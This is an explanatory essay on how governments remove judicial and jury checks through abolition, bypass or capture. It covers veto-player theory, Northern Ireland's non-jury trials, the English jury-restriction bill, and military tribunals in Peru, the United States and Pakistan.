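# How rulers abolish, bypass or capture human gatekeeping roles

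## What a gatekeeper is and three ways to remove one

In government, a gatekeeper is a person or body whose consent an official act needs, either by law or in practice. Familiar examples are judges, jurors, legislators and senior civil servants. A veto point is a stage in a decision at which a gatekeeper can stop it. Rulers who are refused often bargain or back down, but some, in democracies as well as dictatorships, have removed the gatekeeper instead.

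A criminal case shows how veto points work. In a country that uses juries, before a burglary suspect can go to prison, a prosecutor must bring a charge, a judge must accept that the evidence justifies a trial, and a jury must convict. Any of the three can stop the case, but none can imprison the suspect alone. In a burglary case, these steps add some time and expense. They also mean that a president who wants to imprison a newspaper editor needs the cooperation of a prosecutor, a judge and twelve jurors.

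### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) distinguishes institutional veto players, which are created by a constitution, like the US president, House and Senate, from partisan ones, which arise from the way politics works in a country, like the parties in a governing coalition. The theory deals with legislation. "Gatekeeper" is a broader term that also covers jurors who decide a single case and officials who only carry out decisions, but the reasoning about vetoes applies to them too.

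That reasoning depends on which outcomes every veto player would accept in place of the present policy. Tsebelis calls this set of outcomes the winset of the status quo. Large changes become impossible when the winset is small, which happens when veto players are numerous, far apart in their views and internally united.

In an invented case, the law allows police to hold a suspect for 10 days without charge. The government wants 40 days, but its bill needs the consent of an upper house whose members would ideally have 15. If everyone prefers whatever lies closer to their own ideal, the upper house will accept anything between 10 and 20 days, and the government will ask for just under 20. If a president whose ideal is 30 days also has a veto, the president will accept anything between 10 and 50. The range acceptable to everyone is still 10 to 20, so the outcome is the same even though the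 president has full legal power to block the bill. Tsebelis uses the term "absorption rule" for the principle that a veto player whose preferences lie among those of the others makes no difference.

Capture works by the same arithmetic. If the government can replace the upper house's members with people whose ideal is 35 days, the house will accept anything up to 60, and the government gets its 40. The upper house keeps the same constitutional powers.

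Absorption also happens without anyone planning it, because politicians choose many constitutional judges and tend to choose people who think as they do. *Constitutional courts as veto players*, which covers the United States, France and Germany from 1974 to 2009, found that the courts' absorption varied between 11 and 71 per cent. The fact that a court rarely obstructs the government is therefore poor evidence of capture, and how its judges were appointed is a better guide.

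Gatekeepers also protect one another. Tsebelis expects judges and bureaucrats to act more independently where many veto players must agree on legislation, because a divided legislature has trouble overruling them. On this view, the judiciary should matter more in the United States and Italy than in the United Kingdom and Greece, where a single veto player controls legislation. A ruler who wins control of the legislature would therefore weaken the courts even without replacing any judges.

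### Refusal in law and refusal in practice

A clerk in a prosecutor's office has no legal say in whether an editor goes on trial. But the clerk handles the file, and can mislay it for a month, give a copy to a reporter, or resign and leave the work to somebody who may not know how to do it. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, an article by legal scholars, counts this kind of resistance among the real checks on an American president. It points out that the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib all came to light because employees or officers spoke up.

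Practical refusal is weaker than a veto. A superior can usually give the file to someone else, so one clerk's refusal only delays the work. Refusal is harder to get around when many people join in, or when the work needs skills that few others have.

The opposite case, a gatekeeper with a full legal veto but little power to defend it, is just as common in the history of courts. President Melgarejo of Bolivia withheld the Supreme Court judges' pay for so long that all but the chief justice resigned. In Uganda, Idi Amin's regime kidnapped and murdered the chief justice, Benedicto Kiwanuka. *Comparative Court-Packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2022) collects these cases and many milder ones, including judges who left the bench for an ambassadorship or a better pension.

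### What makes refusal possible

Tenure protection, which matters most for judges, is a rule that an office-holder can lose the post only for stated causes, after a fixed term or at a fixed age. In its *Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025), the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommends that judges serve until a specified retirement age. They should be removed only for serious disciplinary or criminal breaches or because they can no longer do the job. For constitutional courts, the Commission favours long, non-renewable terms. A judge who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the people who make appointments.

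Tenure does little good if the ruler picks the judges. The Commission therefore looks for an independent council to handle judicial careers, with at least half its members being judges chosen by their peers. Where parliament elects constitutional judges, the Commission recommends requiring a two-thirds or three-fifths majority, so that the governing party needs votes from outside its own ranks. It also recommends a way to break deadlocks.

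Control over pay and case assignments also matters. *Poland's Rule-of-Law Repair* (Wójcik, 2025) describes how the president of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal can send a sensitive case to a panel of five and fill it with the previous governing party's appointees. Adding new members to the tribunal may then have no effect on the most important cases.

Jurors have no tenure, but they are protected because they serve for one trial, deliberate in private and then return to jobs that the government mostly does not control. A ruler cannot punish the juror who held out for acquittal without finding out who it was. Secret ballots protect legislators and voters in the same way.

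Professional standards also help officials refuse improper requests, though less visibly. Unlike someone who owes their whole career to the ruler, an official who rose by passing examinations and earning colleagues' respect has a reputation to lose by going along, and can usually find work elsewhere.

Civil servants are more likely to refuse an unlawful order if a later government could prosecute them for obeying it. Scholars writing in Lawfare list this risk, along with job protection and private conscience, as reasons why subordinates resist. Judges, however, need protection from personal legal liability, because they are hardly free to give a verdict they could be punished for. The Venice Commission would allow discipline over the content of a judgment only in cases of malice, wilful default or serious misconduct.

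### Abolition, bypass and capture

A president who wants to imprison an editor could remove a gatekeeper in three ways. Abolition ends the gatekeeping role, so nobody's consent is needed at that stage. For example, the president could persuade parliament to end jury trial for offences against state security. Bypass leaves the role in place but sends decisions by a route that avoids it. The president could do this by sending the editor to a military court instead of a jury trial. Capture keeps the role and its powers but fills it with people who will consent. Here, the president could appoint a compliant chief prosecutor and compliant judges.

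The table sorts the main historical methods, and one recent one, under these headings.

| Method | Type | Gatekeeper it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Trial by a judge alone, as in Northern Ireland's Diplock courts | Abolition, for a class of offences | The jury |
| Special tribunals, with their own judges or procedure, including military courts | Bypass | Ordinary judges, and often the jury |
| Emergency decrees, which have the force of law without a prior vote | Bypass | The legislature |
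| Acting officials, who use the powers of an office without the approval its permanent holder needs | Bypass | The chamber that confirms appointments |
| Adding seats to a court | Capture | The court's existing majority |
| Taking over the selection of judges | Capture | The independent selectors, and in time the judges |
| Lowering judges' retirement age | Capture | Older sitting judges |
| Purging and replacing civil servants | Capture | Officials who might object, stall or leak |
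| Software that decides cases in place of officials | Abolition | The official who handled the case |

Some of these cases don't fit neatly into one category. Forcing judges to retire is only half of a capture, because the court just shrinks until someone fills the seats. A purge that leaves the posts empty is closer to abolition. Creating a new court can also look like packing an existing one. The Communist government of Czechoslovakia ran show trials of its opponents in a State Court that existed from 1948 to 1952. Kosař and Šipulová define court-packing as a change to the membership of an existing court, which excludes new bodies like this one. In the terms used here, the State Court was a bypass.

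Capture has advantages for a ruler that the other two methods lack. Abolition is conspicuous, and it leaves the ruler without a verdict or judgment to point to. Kosař and Šipulová observe that a government can use a packed court as a weapon, that packing takes effect at once, and that outsiders often fail to recognise it. Packing is also hard to undo, because the safeguards described above protect the new judges from removal, as they should have protected the old ones.

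### Telling removal from reform

Governments often reorganise courts and ministries, mostly for routine reasons. Ireland, for example, enlarged its Court of Appeal in 2019 to deal with a growing caseload. Accepting every official explanation would be a worse mistake than condemning every such change, because, as Daly (2022) remarks in *“Good” Court-Packing?*, "trust me" is what every canny autocrat says. Observers can check five features of a change without having to guess anyone's motives.

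The stated reason for a measure should fit the measure and stay the same under challenge. Hungary's government first presented a lower retirement age for judges as a way to remove those from the communist era, although most of them had already left. Before the EU's Court of Justice, it argued instead that it wanted a uniform retirement age across public offices and a better mix of ages among judges. Daly would also consider whether a less drastic reform could achieve the same purpose.

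A rule for all holders of an office is less suspect than one that fits only a few known people. But generality alone is weak evidence that a rule isn't aimed at particular people. Hungary's retirement age, for example, applied to everyone but still affected one generation in particular.

The Venice Commission holds that any shortening of constitutional judges' terms should apply only to judges who take office afterwards. A change that spares sitting judges gains the government very little in the short run, which is a good reason to trust it. Timing around elections also matters. In Poland in 2015, the outgoing majority chose successors for two constitutional judges whose terms would not end until after the coming election.

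**Who fills the vacancies** is probably the most informative of the five. A government that creates vacancies but lets an independent council or a cross-party majority fill them has given up most of what it would gain by capturing the role.

**Expiry.** A measure that addresses a temporary problem should have an end date, so that the government must justify it again before extending it. A legislature can still come to renew such measures out of habit.

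Kosař and Šipulová propose a stricter procedure for courts, in which they consider possible justifications in order. If the change is part of a transition from dictatorship to democracy, they accept it without further conditions, but only for a limited time. If it responds to corruption throughout the judiciary, they accept broad vetting, as in Albania, where five of the nine constitutional judges lost their posts after vetting began and three more resigned. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from one of the dismissed judges. If the change responds to earlier illegitimate packing, it must be proportionate. Poland's Law and Justice party failed this test after winning the 2015 election because it responded to the two premature appointments with five of its own. If the aim is a more representative or efficient court, Kosař and Šipulová require support across parties, a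 referendum or the backing of international experts.

These definitions deliberately leave out motive, because a test of motive would let each side approve its own packing. The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet, in *Court-Packing* (2022), doubts that motive can be left out. He argues that governments with large programmes have until about the next election to show results, and that they change institutions to remove obstacles. In his view, nobody can judge the institutional change apart from the programme it serves. People may well judge this way, but opponents need a test they can both use, and they can't both use one that depends on liking the programme.

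In practice, rulers seldom stop at one measure. The Venice Commission notes that lowering a retirement age, enlarging a court or reassigning its cases may each be unobjectionable alone, but that it is often the combination that undermines judicial independence. Even a defensible change can be dangerous if later rulers repeat it. Daly finds that well-intentioned packing of Argentina's Supreme Court in the 1980s set a precedent that later presidents abused.

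### The complaint against unelected obstruction

Elected governments have a real grievance when unelected people block what they promised. Tsebelis declines to say whether many veto players are better than few. Quick change is welcome when a small minority controls the state, as in apartheid South Africa, but not when the status quo protects civil rights. Lawfare's scholars worry about presidential power, but they also see significant benefits in a president being able to carry out a policy agenda.

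Poland is the strongest example of the grievance. A coalition under Donald Tusk took office in December 2023 promising to repair the courts, and in 2024 parliament passed three acts to do so. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, referred all three to the Constitutional Tribunal, which struck them down in 2025. The previous government had captured the tribunal, so the gatekeeper blocking the reforms had a poor claim to independence. Yet the coalition responded to the captured tribunal by bypassing it. Wójcik reports that from March 2024 the coalition did not publish the tribunal's rulings, even those from properly composed panels, and that the Venice Commission criticised this practice.

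Hungary's new government faced a similar problem after the April 2026 election, but it had a majority large enough to amend the constitution. In *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players*, Drinóczi proposes weighing how far each holdover person or body can block reform and how much they contributed to the damage. The Hungarian president can delay laws but not block them permanently, and contributed little to the damage, so removal outside the ordinary impeachment procedure would be hard to justify. The case for removing the Constitutional Court's members is stronger, because the court can annul legislation and its rulings helped to entrench the old government. Drinóczi would still examine each judge individually, considering how they were selected and what they wrote in the important cases, including their dissents.

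## Trials without juries in Northern Ireland

In 1973 the British Parliament abolished jury trial for a long list of serious offences in Northern Ireland, and judges there still try a few defendants alone. The government responsible was democratic and faced a real security problem. It did not change the judges' tenure, so a conviction still required the agreement of a judge the government could not easily dismiss.

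Northern Ireland was then in the worst years of the Troubles, a conflict that ran from the late 1960s to 1998 and killed about 3,500 people. Republican paramilitaries, mostly from the Catholic minority, wanted a united Ireland, while loyalist paramilitaries, mostly from the Protestant majority, wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom. From August 1971 the authorities interned suspects without trial, which caused great anger. The government wanted to try more suspects in court instead, and asked a commission under Lord Diplock, a senior judge, how to do so.

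### The Diplock report and the 1973 Act

Diplock reported in December 1972 that juries were failing for two reasons. Paramilitaries could threaten jurors, who lived in small communities and were easy to find. Jurors could also take sides. A property qualification helped keep juries largely Protestant, and Diplock feared they would acquit loyalists against the evidence. Critics have long complained that the report gave few concrete examples of threats to jurors.

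Parliament put the main proposals into the Northern Ireland (Emergency Provisions) Act 1973. The Act automatically removed the right to a jury for a schedule, or list, of offences that included murder and most firearms and explosives crimes. A Belfast man accused in 1975 of keeping a rifle for the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the largest republican paramilitary group, would therefore be tried by a judge alone. Motive made no difference, so someone who killed a neighbour in a private quarrel would also lose the right to a jury, unless the Attorney General certified that the case should be treated as an ordinary one.

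In many of these trials, the prosecution's main evidence was a confession. Under ordinary law at the time, the prosecution had to prove that a confession was voluntary, meaning that nobody in authority had obtained it by threats or promises. Under the 1973 Act, the judge was to admit a confession unless there was evidence that the police had used torture or inhuman or degrading treatment to get it, and the prosecution could not disprove this. In 1977 Lord Justice McGonigal, a Northern Ireland judge, observed that this wording allowed a moderate degree of physical ill-treatment, although judges kept a discretion to exclude such confessions. In 1987 Parliament added violence and threats of violence to the grounds for excluding a confession.

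In a jury trial, the jurors leave the room while the lawyers argue about whether a confession can be used as evidence, and if the judge excludes it, they never hear of it. A judge sitting alone may have to exclude a confession and then decide whether the defendant is guilty while knowing that he confessed.

A judge who convicts the defendant must give reasons in a written judgment. The defendant can then appeal against the conviction or sentence without a court's permission. Parliament provided these two safeguards in place of the jury. They have some value because juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, which can make it hard for an appeal court to identify their mistakes.

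### The supergrass trials

The system was at its busiest in the 1980s. At its peak it handled around 300 trials a year, according to Lord Caine, a former Northern Ireland minister, in a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Justice and Security (Northern Ireland) Act 2007* (2025). In the same decade the courts faced their most serious test, when the police began to rely on "supergrasses", paramilitaries who testified against dozens of former comrades at once in return for immunity or a lighter sentence, and help starting a new life.

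A supergrass has an obvious reason to tell the police what they want to hear. In a jury trial of that period, the judge had to warn the jurors that it was dangerous to convict on an accomplice's word without independent support. Diplock judges had to give themselves this warning, and several of them convicted defendants despite it.

In 1983 a judge convicted 14 people on the evidence of Joseph Bennett, a member of the loyalist Ulster Volunteer Force. The Court of Appeal quashed all 14 convictions in December 1984. Also in 1983, a court jailed 22 people on the evidence of Christopher Black of the IRA, and 18 of them won their appeals in July 1986. In December 1986 the Court of Appeal freed 24 people convicted on the evidence of Harry Kirkpatrick, of the Irish National Liberation Army, a smaller republican group. Some trial judges had already rejected such evidence. In 1984 Lord Lowry, the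 Lord Chief Justice, rejected the evidence of the IRA supergrass Raymond Gilmour and acquitted 35 defendants. By the end of 1986 prosecutors had stopped using supergrasses on this scale.

The safeguards therefore worked, but slowly. Because the trial judges had written down why they believed each witness, the appeal judges could see the flaws in their reasoning. But the people who won their appeals in the Black case had by then spent nearly three years in prison after conviction, on top of their time in custody before it. Nobody can know whether juries would have believed Black, but the reversals show that judges with secure tenure could still rule against the government after juries were removed.

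### Whether judges grew hardened to defendants

A Diplock judge, unlike a juror, heard similar denials year after year, often about the same police stations. Critics feared that judges would become "case-hardened", so used to disbelieving defendants that they would stop giving each one a fair hearing. In the late 1970s, critics pointed to a falling acquittal rate in the Diplock courts.

The fullest study of how the trials worked is *Judge Without Jury* (1995), by the legal scholars John Jackson and Sean Doran. They watched contested trials in Belfast with and without juries, and interviewed judges and lawyers who worked in both. The comparison was good because the same small group of professionals ran both kinds of trial under broadly the same procedure. But the law, rather than chance, decided which defendants got a jury, so the study could not be a controlled experiment.

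Jackson and Doran found that the two sides still called the witnesses and did most of the questioning, so the judges had not become inquisitors. But the contest between the sides had lost some of its force, which Jackson and Doran called an "adversarial deficit". With no lay audience to persuade, lawyers kept to the points that would matter to another lawyer, and the trial narrowed to whether the prosecution had proved the legal elements of the offence. Jurors can also ask whether a conviction would be just, and can acquit without giving reasons. Even an open-minded judge has little room to do this, because judges have to follow the law.

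On this account, defendants lost something whether or not judges became hardened. Hardening is very difficult to prove, because a falling acquittal rate may equally mean that judges have become less sceptical of the police or that prosecutors have learned what judges require and stopped bringing weak cases.

Recent figures don't suggest that judges convict more readily than juries. The Northern Ireland Office's *Non-Jury Trials* (2024), a consultation paper, gives yearly acquittal rates for defendants who pleaded not guilty between 2007 and 2023. The rate was higher without a jury in eight of those years, lower in eight and the same in one. The yearly rates averaged 23 per cent without a jury and 26 per cent with one from 2007 to 2014, then 29 per cent without and 20 per cent with one from 2015 to 2023.

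The yearly rates behind these averages vary widely. Judges sitting alone acquitted nobody in 2020 and 57 per cent of defendants in 2021, but courts completed only nine non-jury cases in the first year and eight in the second. The cases also differ from those that go to juries. A judge who hears such a case now and then has far less chance to become hardened than one who heard them constantly in the 1980s, so the recent figures do not rule out hardening in the earlier courts.

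### The 2007 Act

By the early 2000s the main paramilitary groups had been on ceasefire for years. Diplock cases averaged 64 a year over the system's last five years, according to the Northern Ireland Office. The Justice and Security (Northern Ireland) Act 2007 then made jury trial the default again for every offence. It removed the old list and let the Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP), who heads the prosecution service, certify that a particular case should go ahead without a jury. Parliament thus replaced the abolition of juries for a class of offences with a bypass that the DPP can use for one case at a time.

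The police or the prosecution service asks for the certificate, and the DPP applies a test in two stages. The DPP must first suspect that at least one of four conditions holds:

- The defendant is, or is an associate of, someone who belongs or once belonged to a proscribed organisation, meaning a banned paramilitary group.
- A proscribed organisation was involved in the offence, or someone committed the offence on its behalf.
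- Someone tried to interfere with the investigation or prosecution on behalf of a proscribed organisation, or with its help.
- The offence arose to some extent from religious or political hostility between people or groups.

The DPP must then be satisfied that this creates a risk that a jury trial would impair the administration of justice. This second stage is the main limit on non-jury trials, because the conditions are broad. Being an associate of someone who left the IRA decades ago meets the first. According to the Northern Ireland Office's *Non-Jury Trials* (2025), the government's response to the consultation, the DPP found that condition met in 93 per cent of the cases with certificates between 2007 and 2024. Interference with the investigation or prosecution, the nearest of the four conditions to jury tampering, featured in only 6 per cent.

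The new trials are much like Diplock trials. A single judge hears the case and gives reasons for any conviction, and the defendant can appeal without permission. Lord Carlile, whose review led to the 2007 changes, told the Lords that critics called the new courts the "I can't believe it's not Diplock" courts. But the number of trials is very different.

| Year | Certificates issued | Certificates refused | Non-jury cases completed | Share of Crown Court cases |
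|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 2021 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 22 | 4 | 8 | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 20 | 3 | 12 | 0.8% |
| 2024 | 17 | 5 | 10 | 0.7% |

The two counts differ mainly because many cases do not finish in the year the DPP issues the certificate. The DPP refused about 6 per cent of requests from 2007 to 2021, but about 17 per cent from 2022 to 2024.

The Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP) can order a trial without a jury by issuing a certificate, and nobody else has to approve it. A defendant can challenge the certificate in court only on grounds of dishonesty, bad faith or other exceptional circumstances, such as an error of law. The certificate names the conditions that the DPP relied on, but the defendant may never see the intelligence behind it. Dennis Hutchings, a former soldier charged over a shooting in 1974, challenged his certificate in the UK Supreme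 Court and lost in 2019. Lord Kerr called the need for the DPP's powers "obvious", given how hard it is to rule out bias among jurors.

The weakest part of the design is that the DPP, who heads the service prosecuting the case, also decides whether the defendant gets a jury. The refusals suggest that successive DPPs have used the power with some restraint, and an independent reviewer found that the prosecution service ran the system "impeccably". But that restraint depends on the office-holder. A government that captured the DPP's office would control who gets a jury in any case that touches on paramilitaries or political hostility. Even the Ulster Unionist Party, which supports the non-jury trials, wants someone to review the DPP's decisions, a request its MP Robin Swann made in a Commons committee debate (Hansard, *Draft Justice and Security (Northern Ireland) Act 2007*, 2025).

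### A temporary measure after nine renewals

Parliament designed the 2007 provisions to last two years. A government can extend them by two years at a time with the approval of both Houses, and the Act sets no limit on the number of extensions. Every government since has extended them. The ninth extension, made in 2025, runs to 31 July 2027.

Supporters of the courts argue that paramilitaries still frighten people. Witnesses are often reluctant to give evidence, and jurors would have the same reasons to be afraid. Northern Ireland is so small that moving a trial to another town or hiding the jurors behind a screen may not protect them. Supporters also expect some jurors to be partisan, especially in cases about killings during the Troubles. They point out that a trial without a jury can protect an unpopular defendant as well as the public.

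Opponents of non-jury trials accept that the danger has not gone away, but they think the government has reversed the burden of proof. Since jury trial is the norm, the government should have to show that each exception is necessary. They also object that non-jury trials make it hard to gather the evidence that could justify ending them. If the riskiest cases never go before a jury, there will be few reports of threats to jurors, and supporters can credit the non-jury trials for that. Evidence of bias is also scarce, because the law forbids researchers to ask jurors about their deliberations.

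The Criminal Justice Act 2003, which also covers England and Wales, already provides a less drastic alternative. It allows a trial without a jury when a judge finds a real and present danger of jury tampering that reasonable precautions would not remove. The prosecution has to prove this to the criminal standard with admissible evidence. Over three recent years, Northern Ireland held 28 non-jury trials under the 2007 Act and none under the 2003 Act. The government argues that the 2003 Act is not enough because secret intelligence about a threat is often inadmissible, waiting for proof would expose jurors to danger, and the Act does not address bias. The argument about bias is strong. The argument about intelligence is a reason to lower the standard of proof, but not a reason for the prosecutor to apply that standard instead of a judge.

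The government's own indicators are mixed. The police recorded 47 shooting incidents and 21 bombings in 2007, compared with 17 and 6 in 2024. The conflict caused no deaths in 2023, for the first time since the series began in 1997. But the share of people who told an annual survey that paramilitaries create fear and intimidation in their area rose from 14 per cent in 2017 to 18 per cent in 2023.

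Some of the evidence for renewal is weaker than it looks. Supporters cited 212 households as having become homeless through paramilitary intimidation in 2022/23. According to an annex in the Northern Ireland Office document that gives this figure, the count also includes people who fled anti-social behaviour, racial abuse or hostility over their sexual orientation.

In 2025 the Secretary of State concluded that security had not improved enough over the previous two years to let the provisions expire. This test is hard to pass because violence has declined gradually, so a government that looks only at the last two years will usually find little change, even if security has improved a lot since 2007. No government has said what level of safety would be enough. The independent reviewer recommended that ministers consider a date for final expiry at the next renewal and give the agencies notice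 of it. Ministers instead asked officials to spend the two years to 2027 studying how Northern Ireland could move away from the provisions.

The expiry dates have forced a debate every two years and probably encouraged safeguards, such as the independent review that ministers promised during the 2017 renewal. But the debate has become routine. Only 17 people and organisations answered the latest consultation. Nine accepted renewal, three opposed it and five took no clear side. Lord Caine, who moved the previous extension as a minister in 2023, told the Lords that he could repeat that speech almost word for word.

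Judges sitting alone have tried some defendants in Northern Ireland for more than fifty years, so the complaint that a temporary measure became permanent is largely right about the law. It is only partly right about how the power is used, because over that time the number of non-jury trials has fallen from around 300 a year to about 10, and the power has stayed limited to the kind of case that first justified it.

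### The plan to restrict juries in England and Wales

Some respondents to the Northern Ireland consultation said that trials without juries suffer more delay, partly because a judge sitting alone can adjourn for long periods without keeping a jury waiting. In England and Wales, by contrast, the government has argued that fewer juries would mean shorter waiting times. The Crown Court there had a backlog of nearly 81,000 cases in June 2026, and almost a third had been waiting a year or more.

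Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, recommended replacing the jury with a judge and two magistrates where the likely sentence was three years or less. Ministers went further and proposed that a judge sit alone. They introduced the measure on 25 February 2026 in the Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). After months of opposition, they dropped this part of the bill on 4 October. The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026) described the abandoned plan as covering cases with a likely sentence of under three years.

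The rest of the bill still reduces the role of juries. When the Ministry of Justice announced the retreat in *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), ministers kept trial by a judge alone for long and technical fraud cases. They also kept a change that affects many more defendants. People accused of a middle band of offences can currently insist on a jury, but under the bill the court will decide where to hear the case. A protester accused of damaging a government building, for example, could have to accept trial by magistrates. JUSTICE, a law reform charity that opposes the restrictions, adds that the bill would let ministers raise the longest sentence magistrates can impose from 12 months to 18 or 24, so magistrates could keep more serious cases.

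Northern Ireland removes the jury because of a danger to the trial itself, and the DPP has to identify that danger in each case. A backlog gives no reason to treat one defendant differently from another, so it could justify removing juries from almost any category of crime. But the English plan was not aimed at the government's opponents, and public resistance defeated its broadest part before it became law.

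The bill completed its report stage in the Commons in October and had its committee stage in the House of Lords in November. By the end of November, JUSTICE had published its briefing for the Lords report stage. After that stage, the bill needs a third reading, and the two Houses must agree on any amendments before it can become law.

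## Special and military tribunals

Northern Ireland removed the jury from some trials but kept the judge. A special tribunal goes further by also taking a chosen class of cases away from the ordinary judges. Those judges still hear burglaries and contract disputes, so most citizens notice no change, and a government can present the tribunal as a narrow measure against terrorists or gangs.

### How the design removes the gatekeeper

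A government can send a special or military court cases involving particular offences, such as treason, particular places, such as power stations, or members of particular groups. Vague definitions give it the most freedom. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights criticised a Peruvian decree for failing to tie the forbidden conduct to terrorist intent. Police could therefore choose the court by treating almost any violent act as terrorism or treason.

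The choice of judges matters just as much, because an army officer who sits as a judge depends for promotion on superiors who may be fighting the defendant's organisation. Rules on evidence and defence can also decide a case without any pressure on the judge. If the defence lawyer sees the file for half an hour and cannot question the police who took the confession, even a fair-minded judge hears only the prosecution's side.

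Appeals to an ordinary court can repair some of this damage, but military appeal courts have the same weaknesses as the courts they supervise.

| Court | Cases it took | Judges | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru's treason courts, from 1992 | Terrorism serious enough to count as treason | Anonymous military officers | Higher military courts |
| Egypt's military courts, under a 2014 decree | Offences at "public and vital facilities" | Serving officers | A higher military court |
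| Pakistan's military courts, 2015–2019 | Terrorism in the name of religion or a sect | Serving officers | A military appeal court, with narrow review by civilian High Courts |
| Turkey's State Security Courts, until 2004 | Offences against state security | Two civilians and, until 1999, one military judge | The ordinary Court of Cassation |

### Peru's faceless judges

On 5 April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori shut down Peru's Congress and courts. The country had been fighting Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, since 1980, and guerrillas had threatened and killed judges. Fujimori then decreed broad new definitions of terrorism and treason. According to NCJRS (1995), he also created a system of "faceless" courts, in which civilian courts tried terrorism and military courts tried treason. Human Rights Watch's *Peru* (1995) reports that the government justified the system as a temporary emergency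 measure.

Faceless judges sat behind one-way glass, spoke through devices that distorted their voices and signed judgments with code numbers. Their anonymity made it harder for guerrillas to find them, but it also meant defendants could not object that a judge was biased or unqualified, or had already ruled on the case.

The military courts were fast because judges had ten days to reach a verdict. Human Rights Watch reported that these courts tried 154 people for treason between August 1992 and January 1993 and convicted 131, or 85 per cent. Of those, 104 received life sentences without parole. The civilian faceless courts were slower, and defendants spent months in prison while they waited because the law required detention until a final verdict.

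An acquittal did not always lead to release. Military courts acquitted María Elena Loayza Tamayo, a university lecturer, and Luis Alberto Cantoral Benavides, a student, of treason. The authorities then sent both to civilian faceless courts, which convicted them of terrorism over the same events. Both defendants later won their cases at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

In 1995 Human Rights Watch estimated that hundreds of the thousands of people tried or convicted in Peru were innocent, and blamed planted evidence, perjury and mistaken identity. Its report *Presumption of Guilt* (1996) described the innocent prisoners as an "open secret" that even Fujimori did not deny. In August 1996 Peru set up a pardon commission, which led to the release of about 500 people within a few years. They had to accept a pardon for crimes they had not committed, because the commission could not overturn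 convictions.

The main legal challenge came from four Chilean members of the Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement, a smaller guerrilla group. Police arrested them in October 1993, and a military judge sentenced them to life in prison in January 1994. Loyola Law School's *Castillo Petruzzi et al v. Peru* describes how they sat through the trial blindfolded and bound to chairs, unable to examine the evidence or cross-examine witnesses. Their lawyers first saw the file the day before the verdict.

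In *Case of Castillo Petruzzi et al. v. Peru* (1999), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the military courts were neither independent nor impartial, since the armed forces were both fighting the insurgents and judging them. The judges' anonymity made this worse because it prevented the defendants from challenging them. The Court declared the proceedings invalid and ordered a new trial, but it did not order the prisoners' release.

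Peru's highest military court refused to comply, and in July 1999 Congress voted to withdraw from the Court's jurisdiction. The Court held that the withdrawal had no immediate effect, and Peru reversed it in 2001, after Fujimori's government collapsed. In January 2003 Peru's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the 1992 decrees and ordered a review of the military and faceless trials.

Few of the most dangerous prisoners benefited. A civilian court retried the four Chileans in 2003, convicted them again and replaced their life sentences with fixed terms. A military court had sentenced Abimael Guzmán, the founder of Shining Path, to life in prison in October 1992, less than a month after his capture. A civilian court with named judges gave him the same sentence in 2006.

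### Courts that resisted and courts that gave way

The classic American ruling against military trials of civilians is *Ex parte Milligan* (1866). During the Civil War, the army arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer, on charges of plotting against the government. A military commission sentenced him to hang, even though Indiana's federal courts had stayed open. The Supreme Court ruled that the army could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were working, and Milligan went free.

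The war had been over for a year by then, and Justice David Davis acknowledged in the opinion that wartime feeling had prevented such calm discussion. The ruling was also easy to avoid. The army arrested William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, over articles attacking the military government of the defeated South. When McCardle appealed, Congress took away the Supreme Court's power to hear the appeal, and the Court accepted this in 1869.

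The US Supreme Court decided *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) while the conflict with al-Qaeda was still going on. Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's driver, faced a military commission at Guantánamo Bay under an order by President George W. Bush. The commission could convict him on evidence he was not allowed to hear. The Court ruled five to three that Congress had not authorised these commissions and that they violated the Geneva Conventions. Congress authorised a revised version less than four months later. The ruling therefore made the president get Congress's consent, but it did not move the cases to ordinary courts.

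Pakistan's courts have sometimes accepted military trials of terrorism suspects and sometimes overturned the convictions. In December 2014 gunmen killed about 150 people, mostly children, at an army-run school in Peshawar. Parliament amended the constitution to let military courts try terrorism suspects for two years, and the Supreme Court upheld the amendment. Parliament renewed the power once, and it lapsed in March 2019. By December 2018, according to the army, the military courts had completed 546 cases, with 310 death sentences, 234 prison terms and two acquittals. The Peshawar High Court set aside more than 70 of the convictions in 2018 and nearly 200 in 2020, but the Supreme Court blocked the releases while the government appealed.

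Military trials returned for a different group of defendants after supporters of Imran Khan, a former prime minister, attacked army buildings in May 2023 following his arrest. The government sent about 100 civilians to military courts under the much older Army Act. In October 2023 five Supreme Court judges ruled these trials unconstitutional. A year later, parliament gave politicians a larger say in choosing the judges who hear constitutional cases. In May 2025 a bench formed under the new rules reversed the 2023 decision by five votes to two, so this step towards capturing the court helped the government keep bypassing the civilian courts. By then, the military courts had already convicted 85 people.

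The 2025 ruling gave the government 45 days to create a right of appeal to the civilian High Courts, but the deadline passed without a new law. Khan's nephew, Hassaan Niazi, was still contesting his transfer to military custody in late 2026. Voice of Vienna's *Pakistan Government Says Convicted Civilian Cannot Claim Fundamental Rights* (2026) reported the Punjab government's reply that civilians convicted of offences against the state cannot rely on fundamental rights. If the court accepts this, civilians convicted by a military court could no longer argue that it should never have tried them.

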